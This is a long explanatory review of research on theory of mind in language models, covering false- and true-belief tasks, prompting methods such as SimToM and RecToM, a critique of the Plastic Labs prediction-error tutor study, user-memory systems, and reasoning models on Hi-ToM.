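The hint in "thinks" is pragmatic, because it goes beyond the word's literal meaning. If people respond to the hint too, a model that does so has learned something real about language. Trott and colleagues reanalyzed the human answers from 2022 and found the same effect. "Thinks" multiplied people's odds of naming the original location by about 2.8, which put them near the middle of the 41 models. But whether the character saw the move affected people more than it affected any model.

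The middle of that group is a lenient standard because many of the models were small and performed near chance. The researchers found that larger models tended to show a stronger wording effect, though Kouwenhoven and colleagues, using a different sample, found it about equal across sizes. In OLMo 2 13B's true-belief answers in the table above, "thinks" multiplies the odds of naming the original location by about 37. This figure isn't strictly comparable with the human one, which adjusts for differences between stories, but the gap is large. The story is explicit that Sean watched Anna move the book, and a reader should give that more weight than a hint in the choice of verb.

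Wording can also lead a model to answer a different question from the one the experimenter intended. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, gave ten open models statements such as "I believe that X", then asked whether the user believed X. Models often said no when X was false, because they checked whether X was true instead of whether the user believed it. Telling the models not to check facts raised their accuracy on false statements with "believe" and similar verbs from 48.3% to 80.7%, so they were able to report the belief in most of the cases they had got wrong.

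Psychologists are having a similar argument about children. Around the age of four, when children begin to pass false-belief tasks, they also begin to fail true-belief ones, and their performance on those doesn't fully recover until they are eight to ten. William Fabricius and colleagues think these children assume that a character who hasn't had an unbroken view of the scene will get it wrong. This rule works when Maxi misses the move, but fails when he sees it and then goes out to play.

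The pragmatic explanation is that the true-belief question confuses children. Schidelko, Huemer and colleagues (2022), in *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks*, point out that people don't normally discuss what someone believes unless that person might be mistaken. A child who is asked this about a character who saw everything may suspect a trick.

Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested the two explanations on 165 children aged four to seven. In the standard true-belief story, children who had passed a false-belief task answered correctly only 20% of the time. In another version, a second character missed the move, and the experimenter asked about both characters. This story is more complicated, but the question makes sense because one of the characters is mistaken. Most children answered correctly about both, even when the character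 who saw the move had left and come back, which the simple rule can't explain.

Fabricius replied that the older children in the sample could explain this success. In *More Evidence for the Standard Account of Theory of Mind Development* (2026), Rakoczy and Schidelko answered that, among children who had passed the false-belief task, every age group got at least 75% of the true-belief questions right. They acknowledge that their analysis of this condition was exploratory, and that children who understand beliefs might still sometimes use a simpler rule.

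OLMo 2 13B doesn't seem to follow Fabricius's rule. Sean leaves the room in the true-belief stories too, yet after "goes to get" the model named the original location in only 10% of them. But the pragmatic explanation doesn't fit all of its errors. Children did better on a character who knew the truth when another character in the story was mistaken. The model did worse on Anna when Sean was mistaken, because his mistake shifted its answer about her towards the wrong location. The two tests differ, since Anna moved the object herself and the model had to complete a sentence about only one character. Rivière and colleagues also didn't ask people about Anna, so we don't know whether adults would make the same error. Still, the hint in "thinks" is the same whether or not Sean saw the move, so it can't explain why his ignorance changes the model's answer about Anna.

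## Which prompting methods improve performance, and by what means?

Prompting methods raise scores on false-belief tasks most when they separate what a character saw from what happened. In June 2026, one such method raised GPT-5.4's score from 78% to 100% on a test with up to four layers of belief. But some of these methods supply part of the reasoning, so a higher score doesn't always show that the model can reason about beliefs.

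The examples below use the story about Mia's ball, with a question added at the end, to show what each kind of method adds. The quoted model replies are invented and show the methods working as intended.

> Mia and Tom are in the playroom. Mia puts her ball in the box. Mia goes outside. Tom moves the ball to the basket. Where will Mia look for the ball?

### Instructions and worked examples

The simplest method is to add "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, so that the model writes a chain of thought before it answers:

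> Mia put the ball in the box and went outside. Tom moved it to the basket while she was out, so she doesn't know it is there. She will look in the box.

Experimenters can also put solved examples before the question. Moghaddam and Honey (2023) used two in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*. In one, Anne makes lasagna in a blue dish and leaves. Ian then eats the lasagna and fills the dish with spaghetti. The worked answer explains that Anne wasn't there, so she doesn't think the dish contains spaghetti.

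"Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting" tested four OpenAI models on 16 short stories, 20 times each. When the prompt included worked examples and an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4's score rose from 79% to 100%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 50% to 91%, and davinci-003's from 63% to 83%. Davinci-002, the only one of the four that OpenAI had not trained on human feedback about its answers, did not improve. People scored 87%, but they had only 18 seconds to read each story before the question appeared on a new screen.

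GPT-3.5 Turbo improved partly because the extra prompts led it to give a definite answer. Without them, it often replied that the story didn't give enough information, which Moghaddam and Honey usually counted as wrong.

The step-by-step instruction is less reliable on its own. It added 10 points for GPT-4 and 6 for GPT-3.5 Turbo in this study, but on *ToMBench* it almost never improved scores and sometimes lowered them.

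### Answering from the character's perspective

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, divided the task between two prompts. In the first stage of their method, SimToM, the model lists only the events that Mia knows about:

> Mia and Tom are in the playroom. Mia puts her ball in the box. Mia goes outside.

The second prompt contains only these sentences, an instruction to answer as Mia, and the original question. It leaves out Tom's move, so the box is the only place mentioned for the ball. The idea comes from simulation theory, which holds that people understand others by imagining themselves in their position.

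Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on ToMi and on BigToM, a 2023 benchmark with more natural stories that GPT-4 helped to write. On BigToM's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5's score rose from 41% to 70.5% with SimToM. GPT-4, which had less room to improve, scored 89% with the question alone, 92% with SimToM and 93% with the step-by-step instruction.

The results on ToMi show why it matters to check true beliefs as well:

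| Model | Prompt | False belief | True belief | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Question only | 67% | 54% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | Step by step | 34% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-3.5 | SimToM | 81% | 51% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | Question only | 26% | 91% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | Step by step | 74% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-4 | SimToM | 88% | 82% | 85% |

SimToM raised GPT-3.5's false-belief score by 14 points, but the average of its false-belief and true-belief scores rose by only 5. The step-by-step instruction made GPT-3.5 better on true beliefs and much worse on false ones. GPT-4's improvement with SimToM is more convincing because its average rose by 27 points, even though its true-belief score fell.

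Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, split the filtering into smaller steps. In their method, PercepToM, the model first writes down who perceived each event:

> Mia puts her ball in the box: Mia, Tom. Mia goes outside: Mia, Tom. Tom moves the ball to the basket: Tom.

A simple program then deletes every sentence that Mia did not perceive, and the model answers from the remaining sentences. Jung and colleagues report that this improved scores significantly, especially on false-belief tasks.

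Filtering works when a belief depends only on which events a character perceived. *MuSeToM* (2026) points out that filtering doesn't address whether a new cue is strong enough to change someone's mind. For example, if Mia comes back and hears the bell inside her ball jingle in the basket, a filter would keep the sentence about the sound, but the model would still have to judge whether the sound is enough to change her belief.

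Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, left the story intact and fixed the first words of the reply instead. The model has to continue from there:

> Let's put ourselves in Mia's shoes. She put the ball in the box before she went outside, and she didn't see Tom move it.

Researchers tested the Shoes-of-Others prefix on *ToMBench* and on ToMATO, a set of questions about conversations, because they wanted a method that also works when nothing in the story changes location. On ToMATO's first-order questions, the prefix raised Llama 3 8B's score from 55% to 67.5%, compared with 64% when the model's reply began with the step-by-step sentence. The larger Llama 3 70B improved only from 81% to 83% with the prefix.

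Llama 3 8B's score fell to 52% when the researchers put the same sentence in the prompt as an instruction instead of fixing it as the first words of the answer. In a further test on ToMATO, replacing the character's name with "others" cut the score from 63% to 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The model scored far higher with no prefix at all, so the vaguer sentence must have misled it or kept it from giving a usable answer.

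### Metacognitive instructions

Metacognitive prompting has a model produce thoughts about a task, then examine or revise them before it answers. According to *Think²* (2026), the version that Wang and Zhao published in 2024 has five stages: comprehension, judgment, evaluation, decision and confidence. For Mia's story, they might look like this:

> The question is about where Mia will look, which may not be where the ball is. My first judgment is that she will look in the basket. But Tom moved the ball there after she left, so she can't know it is there. I therefore conclude that she will look in the box, and my confidence is high.

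*Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) describes these as hand-written prompts for improving a model's general understanding. They contain no advice about beliefs, so they help with the Mia example only if the model detects its mistake during the evaluation stage.

Foresee and Reflect is more specific. Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, designed it for a task in which the model has to choose whom to help. They took stories from ToMi, added that two characters plan to use the object soon, and asked who would benefit most from information. The model first predicts what each character will do and what might go wrong, and then considers whether it can help now:

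> Mia will probably look in the box and not find her ball. I can help by telling her that it is in the basket. Tom knows where the ball is, so he doesn't need help.

With the prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 50% to 71%, while people scored about 90%. Both parts of the prompt contributed, as GPT-4 scored 53% without the predictions and 60% without the reflection. When the researchers inserted irrelevant predictions, such as that a character would go to bed, it scored 42%, lower than the 50% it scored without the method.

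The prompt also helped on two of three sets of stories with new structures. GPT-4 scored 95% and 100% on these, compared with 36% and 79% with the step-by-step instruction. On the third set, where two objects moved between two rooms, GPT-4 scored higher with the step-by-step instruction (71%) than with the prompt (56%).

Later metacognitive methods focus on users. MetaMind (2025) divides reflection among several cooperating agents, and other researchers make models reflect on their failed predictions about a user.

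### Tracking beliefs outside the model

A program can also do some of the belief tracking for the model. SymbolicToM (2023) records each character's beliefs in a graph and gives the model only the sentences that fit the relevant graph. In the published results that Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) collected in *UserHarness*, SymbolicToM scores 98.6% on ToMi but only 44.5% on Hi-ToM, a benchmark of higher-order beliefs. Jung and colleagues note that SymbolicToM needs new hand-written algorithms for each type of input.

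Thought Tracing (2025) follows several hypotheses about a character's mental state. DEL-ToM (2025) uses dynamic epistemic logic, a formal way of describing how events change what people know and believe.

The method from June 2026 is RecToM, which Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Mind the Perspective*. The model first turns each event into facts that become true or stop being true. A program then updates the state of the world *s* after each event *t*:

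*s*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋₁ \ facts that stop being true) ∪ facts that become true

When Tom moves the ball, the program removes "the ball is in the box" and adds "the ball is in the basket". RecToM then builds a version of this record for Mia. Her version copies the state of the world where she can observe it and otherwise keeps her earlier belief, which only events she observed can change.

For a second-order belief, RecToM repeats this step. Suppose Mia secretly watches through the window as Tom moves the ball, and the question is where Tom thinks she will look. RecToM builds Tom's version of events, which leaves out Mia at the window, and then builds Mia's version from Tom's instead of from the full story:

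| Event | Where the ball is | Where Mia thinks it is | Where Tom thinks Mia thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia puts the ball in the box | box | box | box |
| Mia goes outside | box | box | box |
| Tom moves the ball while Mia secretly watches | basket | basket | box |

Each extra layer of belief takes one more repetition. At the end, the model only has to output the ball's location in the last version.

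Lei and colleagues compared RecToM with SimToM and with step-by-step prompting on four models from 2025 and 2026. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers with the step-by-step instruction, SimToM and RecToM, in that order:

| Model | BigToM (first-order) | FANToM (first- and second-order) | Hi-ToM (up to fourth-order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.5 | 88.0 / 93.2 / 97.5 | 77.8 / 89.8 / 100 |
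| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.8 / 98.0 / 99.0 | 83.0 / 85.5 / 91.4 | 92.3 / 91.3 / 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.3 / 94.8 / 98.5 | 81.5 / 86.1 / 89.8 | 90.5 / 90.8 / 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93.3 / 88.0 / 99.0 | 68.8 / 75.3 / 86.1 | 76.0 / 83.8 / 99.5 |

These newer models still benefit, but less on simple stories. SimToM raised GPT-3.5's false-belief score on BigToM by almost 30 points in 2023, but it helped none of the four newer models on that test and lowered the scores of three. It still helped all four with FANToM's conversations. RecToM improved every score, most of all on higher-order beliefs, but it used far more text. GPT-5.4 needed about 6,600 tokens per Hi-ToM question with RecToM, compared with about 600 with step-by-step prompting.

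### Revealing an ability or doing the hard step

A prompt may reveal an ability the model already had, or it may do the hard step for the model. Researchers can distinguish the two with ablations, removing one part of the prompt to see whether the score falls.

Moghaddam and Honey checked whether their models were just copying the reasoning in the worked examples. They replaced the examples about beliefs with examples about photographs or the physical consequences of an event, which don't mention anyone's state of mind. Scores still rose on the belief stories that the models had previously got wrong, so the models must have inferred that an absent person doesn't know what happened without an example to copy. This is good evidence that the prompts revealed an ability, though it comes from only four stories for GPT-4 and six for davinci-003.

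SimToM's gains are harder to interpret because the method removes events the character didn't see. The filtered story no longer contains a false belief, so even a model that always names the object's latest location will answer correctly. When people did the filtering, GPT-3.5 scored 96% on ToMi's false-belief questions, but this shows only that it could understand the filtered stories, since the people had already worked out what each character knew.

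GPT-3.5 scored 81% when it filtered the stories itself, but the prompt also gave it rules about who knows what, such as that characters know what happens in a room while they are in it but not after they leave. To test the effect of these rules, Wilf and colleagues added them to the step-by-step prompt. GPT-3.5's false-belief score rose from 34% to 79%, nearly as high as with SimToM, while its true-belief score fell from 78% to 48%. The researchers concluded that the rules had not inflated SimToM's advantage, because the overall score hardly changed. But the large gain on false-belief questions was mostly offset by the large loss on true-belief questions. On the false-belief questions, the rules can account for most of SimToM's advantage over step-by-step prompting.

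The BigToM prompt reveals even more of the solution. It instructs the model to check whether the last sentence says that the character noticed the unexpected event and, if not, to delete everything from that event onwards. A model could do this without any concept of belief.

Another ablation shows how much hiding the event matters. Wilf and colleagues put the rules and both stages into a single prompt, so GPT-3.5 could still see the full story when it answered. It scored 59% on ToMi's false-belief questions, worse than the 67% it got from the question alone. Using two prompts wasn't enough on its own either. GPT-3.5 scored only 32% when the first prompt asked for general reasoning instead of a filtered story.

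Jung and colleagues found a similar difficulty in eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, the models identified who had perceived each sentence in ToMi with 78% accuracy, and each utterance in FANToM with 93% accuracy. Yet even when given the correct list of perceivers for every sentence, they did worse on false beliefs than on true ones, and usually no better than without the list. They could often tell that Mia had missed the move, but the move still influenced their answers. PercepToM's program removes this difficulty by deleting the sentence that describes the move. Its success therefore suggests that the models can track who sees what, but doesn't show that they can use this to work out what someone believes.

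Qian and colleagues' method, UserHarness, records what each character observes and believes, then checks which answer is consistent with the record. One version uses only hand-written rules and no language model. It scored 100% on ToMi and 86% on Hi-ToM, and averaged 75.6% across five benchmarks, compared with 72.6% for GPT-5.4 answering directly. The team had refined the rules on the test questions, though without seeing the answers, so the rules may exploit regularities in the benchmarks. They scored only 7% on BigToM, where the wording varies more, but UserHarness scored 95% there when Qwen3 32B helped interpret the text.

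They also asked GPT-5.4 to keep a similar record in its reply. On BigToM, this raised its score from 87% to 98%, the same score as with UserHarness. The prompt seems to have revealed an ability in GPT-5.4, because no program did the tracking. On ToMi, the same instruction raised its score from 80% to 86%, while UserHarness raised it to 100%. Since the rules also score 100% without a model, the remaining 14 points are not evidence of GPT-5.4's ability.

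RecToM falls between these cases. GPT-5.4 still scored 100% on Hi-ToM when Lei and colleagues had the model, rather than the program, update the facts. Its score fell to 93% when they removed the written states and kept only a list of the events each character had observed. GPT-5.4 can therefore carry out the whole procedure, but people supplied that procedure and the rules about who can observe what. The researchers acknowledge that RecToM depends on such rules and may need more work for situations where nobody has specified them.

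### Do these methods help people in conversation?

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains on story-based tests carry over to live use. They adapted SimToM's perspective-taking and the Foresee and Reflect method for conversation and applied them to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They also fine-tuned models on theory-of-mind data. These methods improved scores on existing theory-of-mind benchmarks.

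None of the prompting methods produced a statistically significant improvement in helping simulated users complete tasks such as solving maths problems, editing documents or writing code. In conversations about exam-style questions, GPT-4o got 83.2% right without any method, 83.4% with Foresee and Reflect, and 82.6% with perspective-taking.

Both prompting methods did somewhat better in conversations about emotional problems. On one set, both raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.37 to 7.58, a significant gain. Fine-tuning had side effects in the smaller model, Llama. Reinforcement learning, for instance, lowered its rating for ethical conduct by 0.35 to 0.40 points.

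The researchers then had 100 people discuss a personal problem, such as a job crisis, with either the GPT-4o or the Llama versions. In each of three rounds, participants ranked anonymous replies from the different versions. Among the GPT-4o versions, the average rank (lower is better) was 2.43 for perspective-taking, 2.48 for Foresee and Reflect, and 2.53 for the unmodified model. The differences were not significant for GPT-4o (p = 0.52) or Llama (p = 0.94). A study of this size could have missed a small preference, but the results show no sign of a benefit that most people would notice.

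One likely reason is that SimToM works by deleting events from a complete story, and in a conversation the model has no complete story. It has to guess what the user knows or wants. Wilf and colleagues had already run into this problem when they tested SimToM on 30 questions about real-life texts such as blog posts. GPT-3.5 sometimes inferred a plausible reason for someone's behaviour, but often made one up.

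## Does learning from wrong predictions help a model predict its user?

Learning from wrong predictions may help a model predict its user, but the only direct test was small and had several flaws. In 2023 the company Plastic Labs had GPT-4 predict students' next messages to an AI tutor and store a fact about the student when a prediction was wrong. GPT-4 rated 36% of its predictions as good, compared with 28% for a version of the tutor without this method. Leer, Trost and Voruganti (2023), in *Violation of Expectation via Metacognitive Prompting Reduces Theory of Mind Prediction Error*, attribute the difference to learning from errors, but the two versions also differed in other ways.

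The idea comes from predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive and learns from the errors. A simple rule of this kind is

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (observation − old estimate)

If the prediction was right, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. The number *k* sets how much a single error counts. Leer and colleagues cite Jorie Koster-Hale and Rebecca Saxe, who described reduced brain activity in response to predictable behaviour as a sign that theory of mind may work this way. They also cite Onishi and Baillargeon's infant experiment, which did not test whether infants learn from surprise. A more relevant citation is a 2022 study by Garvin Brod and colleagues, which found that people learn surprising information better if they explicitly predict the outcome first.

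### The loop

The tutor, Bloom, coached students in reading comprehension and writing, according to Plastic Labs' *Open Sourcing Tutor GPT*. The table follows one turn with an invented student, Leo, who is revising an essay. Bloom has just asked him for the main claim of his second paragraph.

| Step | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | GPT-4 reasons about Leo's state of mind, lists likely replies and names information that would help | Leo seems unsure. He will probably suggest a claim. It would help to know how he handles open questions. |
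| Retrieve | A program searches the stored facts about Leo for that information | Leo likes to see an example before he tries something. |
| Revise | GPT-4 rewrites its prediction using the retrieved facts | Leo will ask for an example of a main claim. |
| Compare | Leo asks Bloom to rewrite the paragraph because the essay is due in an hour, and GPT-4 describes how this differs from its prediction | I expected him to ask for an example. He wants a finished paragraph because he is short of time. |
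| Derive | GPT-4 turns the difference into one or more facts | Leo asks for finished text when a deadline is close. |
| Store | A program checks that the fact is new and saves it | The fact is available for later predictions. |

This is a form of metacognitive prompting, so GPT-4 itself doesn't change. The "error" is a description in English rather than a number, and the system stores what it learns as text in a database. The loop has no equivalent of *k*, so it has no explicit way to give a trivial surprise less weight than an important one.

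### The A/B test

Leer and colleagues ran both versions of Bloom on its website, one with the method and a control that predicted each message from the past conversation alone. They kept conversations of at least three turns, 59 with the method and 55 without. GPT-4 then read the tutor's last message, the prediction and the student's actual reply, and gave the prediction one of five ratings.

| Rating | With the method | Without the method |
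|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 35 (10.6%) | 96 (15.1%) |
| Somewhat accurate | 78 (23.7%) | 77 (12.1%) |
| Neutral | 17 (5.2%) | 22 (3.5%) |
| Poor | 90 (27.4%) | 170 (26.7%) |
| Wrong | 109 (33.1%) | 272 (42.7%) |
| Total messages | 329 | 637 |

The main test excluded neutral ratings and counted the top two ratings as good and the bottom two as bad. On that count, 113 of 312 predictions were good with the method and 173 of 615 without it.

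The reported chi-square is 5.97 (p ≈ 0.015), but the printed formula gives about 6.35 (p ≈ 0.012). The reported value matches the test with a continuity correction, which some statistical software applies by default to tables of this size. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, and neither does leaving out the neutral ratings. If those are counted as not good, the shares of good ratings are 34% and 27%, and the difference is still significant by the same test.

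They also reported a 51% relative increase in "somewhat" ratings, but a rise from 12.1% to 23.7% is a 96% increase. The 22.4% relative decrease they reported in "wrong" ratings is correct.

A more serious problem is that the test treats every message as independent. Messages from one conversation share a student, a topic and a style of writing, so a student who is easy to predict once is probably easy to predict again. A common correction divides the chi-square by

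*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

where *m* is the average number of messages in a conversation and *r* is the correlation between ratings from the same conversation. Here *m* is about 8. If *r* were only 0.1, *D* would be about 1.7, and the chi-square of 6.35 would fall to 3.7, just below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Leer and colleagues did not report *r*, so we can't tell whether the result would survive the correction.

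### Other explanations for the difference

Conversations averaged 5.6 messages with the method and 11.6 without it. Leer and colleagues think this was partly because the extra steps made Bloom slower to reply. The shorter conversations could produce better ratings without any learning if students' messages become harder to predict as a conversation goes on, or lead the test to understate the benefit if they become easier to predict. Impatient students may also have left the slower version before their third turn, which would have excluded them from the analysis.

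The two versions of the tutor also received different messages from students. Bloom used the stored facts when writing its replies, so the method could change what students said as well as how well GPT-4 predicted it. For example, if the stored facts show that Leo is short of time, the tutor might ask whether he wants to start with the first sentence, and a reply of "yes" is easy to predict.

GPT-4 graded its own predictions, which Leer and colleagues acknowledged was a naive form of assessment. This is a concern because *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) found that a language model acting as judge was unreliable and could give high scores to meaningless predictions. In that project, a model had to predict the next response from a user or a software tool.

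A lenient judge may have favored the revised predictions if they were easier to rate as partly right. GPT-4 gave them fewer "wrong" and "very accurate" ratings, and almost twice the share of "somewhat accurate" ones. Leer and colleagues describe this as a smoothing effect that improves the predictions overall. Revising a prediction may instead make it broader. A prediction that Leo feels pressed and might ask for help, an example or a rewrite is rarely completely wrong, but it is less exact.

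Plastic Labs later reported in *Loose theory of mind imputations are superior to verbatim response predictions* that predicting a user's exact words was very hard and not very useful. It argued instead for open-ended guesses about what the user feels, wants and knows, partly because a guess that makes many claims is more likely to contain something useful. That is a sensible way to design a tutor, but it makes a five-point rating of overall accuracy harder to interpret.

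Even if the predictions did improve, the test can't show that learning from errors caused the improvement. The method added stored facts and a second attempt at each prediction, and the researchers did not test either one separately. They also did not compare facts derived from errors with ordinary notes. In the invented example, Leo says his essay is due in an hour. A program that only noted what students say would have recorded the deadline without predicting anything.

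A fairer test would use the same recorded conversations for every version. One version would have no stored facts, one would have notes taken directly from the student's messages, and one would have facts derived from errors, and all three would revise their predictions. With an open model, researchers could also avoid a judge by measuring how much the facts *f* reduce the surprisal of the student's actual message *u* after conversation *c*:

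S(*u* | *c*) − S(*u* | *c*, *f*) = ln [P(*u* | *c*, *f*) / P(*u* | *c*)]

A positive value means the facts made the message less surprising. Leer and colleagues suggested a measure like this for future work, but could not use it because GPT-4's interface was closed.

### Predicting a message is not identifying a belief

The study's title refers to "theory of mind prediction error", but the ratings compared predictions with students' messages, not with their beliefs. GPT-4 could predict that Leo will ask for a rewrite because students often do, without inferring anything about him. It could also correctly infer that he thinks his paragraph has no main claim and still fail to predict what he types. In a false-belief task, the experimenter knows what the character believes because the story determines it, but nobody checked what Bloom's students believed.

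The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) nevertheless cites the study as showing that metacognitive prompting can improve theory of mind in language models. The data support only the narrower conclusion that GPT-4 gave somewhat better ratings to predictions made with the method.

### Later tests

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, and research on the underlying task is sparse. *OnePred* (2026), which trains models to predict a user's next query, describes the problem as little studied and reports no known benchmark dedicated to open-ended predictions.

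Plastic Labs ran a better-controlled test of message prediction in early 2025, described in *Can AI Models Predict What You'll Say Next*. Models read 123 conversation snippets from the company's own Discord channels and chose the real next message from four options, three of which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written. Because each question had a known answer, no model had to judge the results.

Almost every model did better when it also received earlier messages or a short personality profile based on them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, scoring nearly 60% with the profile, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Plastic Labs acknowledged that Claude may have had an advantage in recognising the options it had written. With 123 snippets, the margin of error on a score of 60% is about nine points either way.

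This is reasonable evidence that background information about people helps models predict them. But Llama 3.3 70B wrote the profiles from ordinary messages, not from failed predictions, so the result doesn't show that errors are especially informative.

Two independent projects from 2026 use errors more directly. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PreCoMem*, describe a memory system that stores beliefs about a user, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. It doesn't predict the next message. It retrieves the beliefs relevant to each new message and calculates how badly they fit:

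*x* = ρ [λ*d*₁ + (1 − λ)*d*₂]

Here *d*₁ is the difference in meaning between the message and the retrieved beliefs, *d*₂ is how strongly the message contradicts those beliefs, and λ is 0.5. The factor ρ is low when the search returns many equally good matches, so the system reacts less when it isn't clear which belief is relevant. The researchers call *x* "effective surprisal", although it isn't the negative logarithm of a probability.

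Suppose the system has stored that a user prefers coffee, with a confidence of 0.9, and she now says she has switched to tea. With *d*₁ = 0.6, *d*₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, *x* is 0.72. Any value above 0.6 counts as a reliable contradiction, so the system saves the preference for tea and lowers its confidence in the preference for coffee to as little as 0.44. If ρ were 0.5, *x* would be 0.40, and the system would save the preference for tea only as a tentative hypothesis. If *x* is 0.2 or less, the system strengthens its existing beliefs.

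With GPT-4.1, PreCoMem scored 85.1% on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, while the best rival scored 84.0%. With GPT-4o mini, setting *x* to zero cut PreCoMem's score from 73.6% to 31.5%, but that drop exaggerates the value of surprise because, with *x* at zero, the system can only strengthen old beliefs, not add new ones. In a better comparison, letting the language model make the whole decision about what to write to memory lowered the score by only about three points.

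The most relevant result comes from a test that Zhong and colleagues designed themselves, in which users' preferences gradually reverse. Their system eventually answered 84% of the questions correctly. Without the step that weakens contradicted beliefs, it reached only 77% and took longer to recover from the change. This suggests that responding to contradictions helps a system keep up with a user who changes, but it doesn't show that the system has to predict what the user will say.

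The other project, *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), does make predictions. Its counselling system, PUMA, estimates how ready a client is to change a habit. It predicts how each possible reply would affect the client, chooses a reply, and updates its estimate when the client answers. When PUMA ran on Qwen3 8B, 75.9% of simulated clients reached the stage of preparing to change, compared with 62.1% when the researchers withheld the predictions from the part of the system that chooses replies. These percentages fit a sample of 29 clients, which would make the difference only four clients.

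PUMA also did well on expert-labelled transcripts of counselling conversations. It predicted the client's next state correctly 53.2% of the time, compared with at most 43.0% for a long prompt, even with a larger model. Predicting a client's state comes closer to testing an inference about someone's mind than predicting a message does, though the labels are still other people's judgments of what the client said. But Luo and colleagues didn't test a version that made the same predictions without learning from its errors, so their results, like those of the Bloom study, don't show whether that learning helped.

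Plastic Labs has since given prediction a smaller role. Its *Memory as Reasoning* (2025) argues that people rely on prediction and surprise because their brains have limited resources, and that language models can instead draw logical conclusions from everything a user says. The documentation for Honcho, the memory product the company now sells, describes one component that draws conclusions from incoming messages and another that later looks for patterns among them. Neither description mentions predicting the next message.

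### Privacy and manipulation

A system that learns about users in this way collects information they never chose to give. Leer and colleagues call their approach "entirely passive" and assumed that users did not know the model was making predictions about them. They expected users to become harder to predict if they found out.

They warned that such data could lead to invasions of privacy, identity theft, manipulation and discrimination. They wanted developers to at least encrypt it, and saw a strong case for letting users hold the keys, possibly without the company having access. They also proposed rules limiting which programs can read the data, and hardware that protects it while a model uses it.

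These measures protect against theft and unauthorised access better than against manipulation. A tutor has to use facts about Leo to adapt to him, and the company that writes the tutor's instructions decides how it uses those facts. Knowing that Leo asks for finished text when a deadline is close could help the tutor plan a shorter lesson, or help the company choose when to offer him a paid essay-writing service.

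## Does longer reasoning help?

Longer reasoning helps models answer simple questions about beliefs, but it is sometimes associated with worse answers when a question nests three or four beliefs. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning on three benchmarks. The reasoning models did better on one, worse on another, and had mixed results on the third. Gong and colleagues attribute the worse results to overlong reasoning and a tendency to match answers to the options. A cap on output length may also explain part of the result.

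### The three benchmarks

*HI-TOM* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests higher-order beliefs with program-generated stories about five characters who move an object and leave one at a time. In one story, Emma moves a pear to a blue suitcase and leaves, and Charlotte leaves after her. Aiden then moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves, and Isabella moves it again before she goes. Outside, Aiden tells everyone that the pear is in a blue drawer.

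Under the benchmark's rules, a listener believes a speaker who left the room later than the listener did, so Charlotte believes Aiden, but Isabella doesn't. The questions run from order zero (where the object really is) to order four. Each has 15 options, so guessing gets about 7% right. GPT-4 scored 58% in June 2023, and 60% when it explained its reasoning step by step.

*ToMATO* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations between two copies of Llama 3 70B playing characters with different goals and personalities. Before each remark, the model wrote down what its character thought, wanted or felt, or what the character believed about the other's state of mind. The other copy never saw these thoughts, so the characters often misunderstood each other. Each question is about the state of mind behind a remark. The right answer is the thought the model wrote at that point, and the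 three wrong options come from the same character's other thoughts. People scored 87.3%.

*ToMBench* consists of short stories written by people. Besides beliefs, it covers desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge and remarks that aren't meant literally.

### Five comparisons

Gong and colleagues tested nine models, all from 2025 or earlier. For the two Qwen3 models they could switch reasoning on and off, so those comparisons hold the model constant. The other pairs also differ in training. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers without reasoning, then with it:

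| Pair | *ToMBench* | ToMATO | Hi-ToM, all orders | Hi-ToM, first order | Hi-ToM, fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o3 | 79.7 / 81.8 | 82.2 / 81.7 | 60.7 / 74.7 | 69.2 / 91.2 | 38.3 / 46.7 |
| GPT-4o / o4-mini | 79.7 / 80.3 | 82.2 / 79.2 | 60.7 / 54.7 | 69.2 / 73.1 | 38.3 / 24.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 76.3 / 80.1 | 78.2 / 74.9 | 69.4 / 54.9 | 65.0 / 76.2 | 60.8 / 19.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.4 / 72.9 | 70.5 / 64.8 | 55.8 / 48.1 | 66.7 / 67.9 | 36.7 / 20.8 |
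| Qwen3 32B | 75.4 / 77.5 | 73.2 / 71.4 | 58.6 / 68.0 | 62.9 / 77.5 | 40.4 / 44.6 |

The reasoning model scored higher in every pair on ToMBench and lower in every pair on ToMATO, though o3 trailed GPT-4o there by only half a point. On Hi-ToM, the reasoning model scored higher in two of the five comparisons. The largest gap was on fourth-order questions, where DeepSeek-V3 got 61% right and R1 got 20%.

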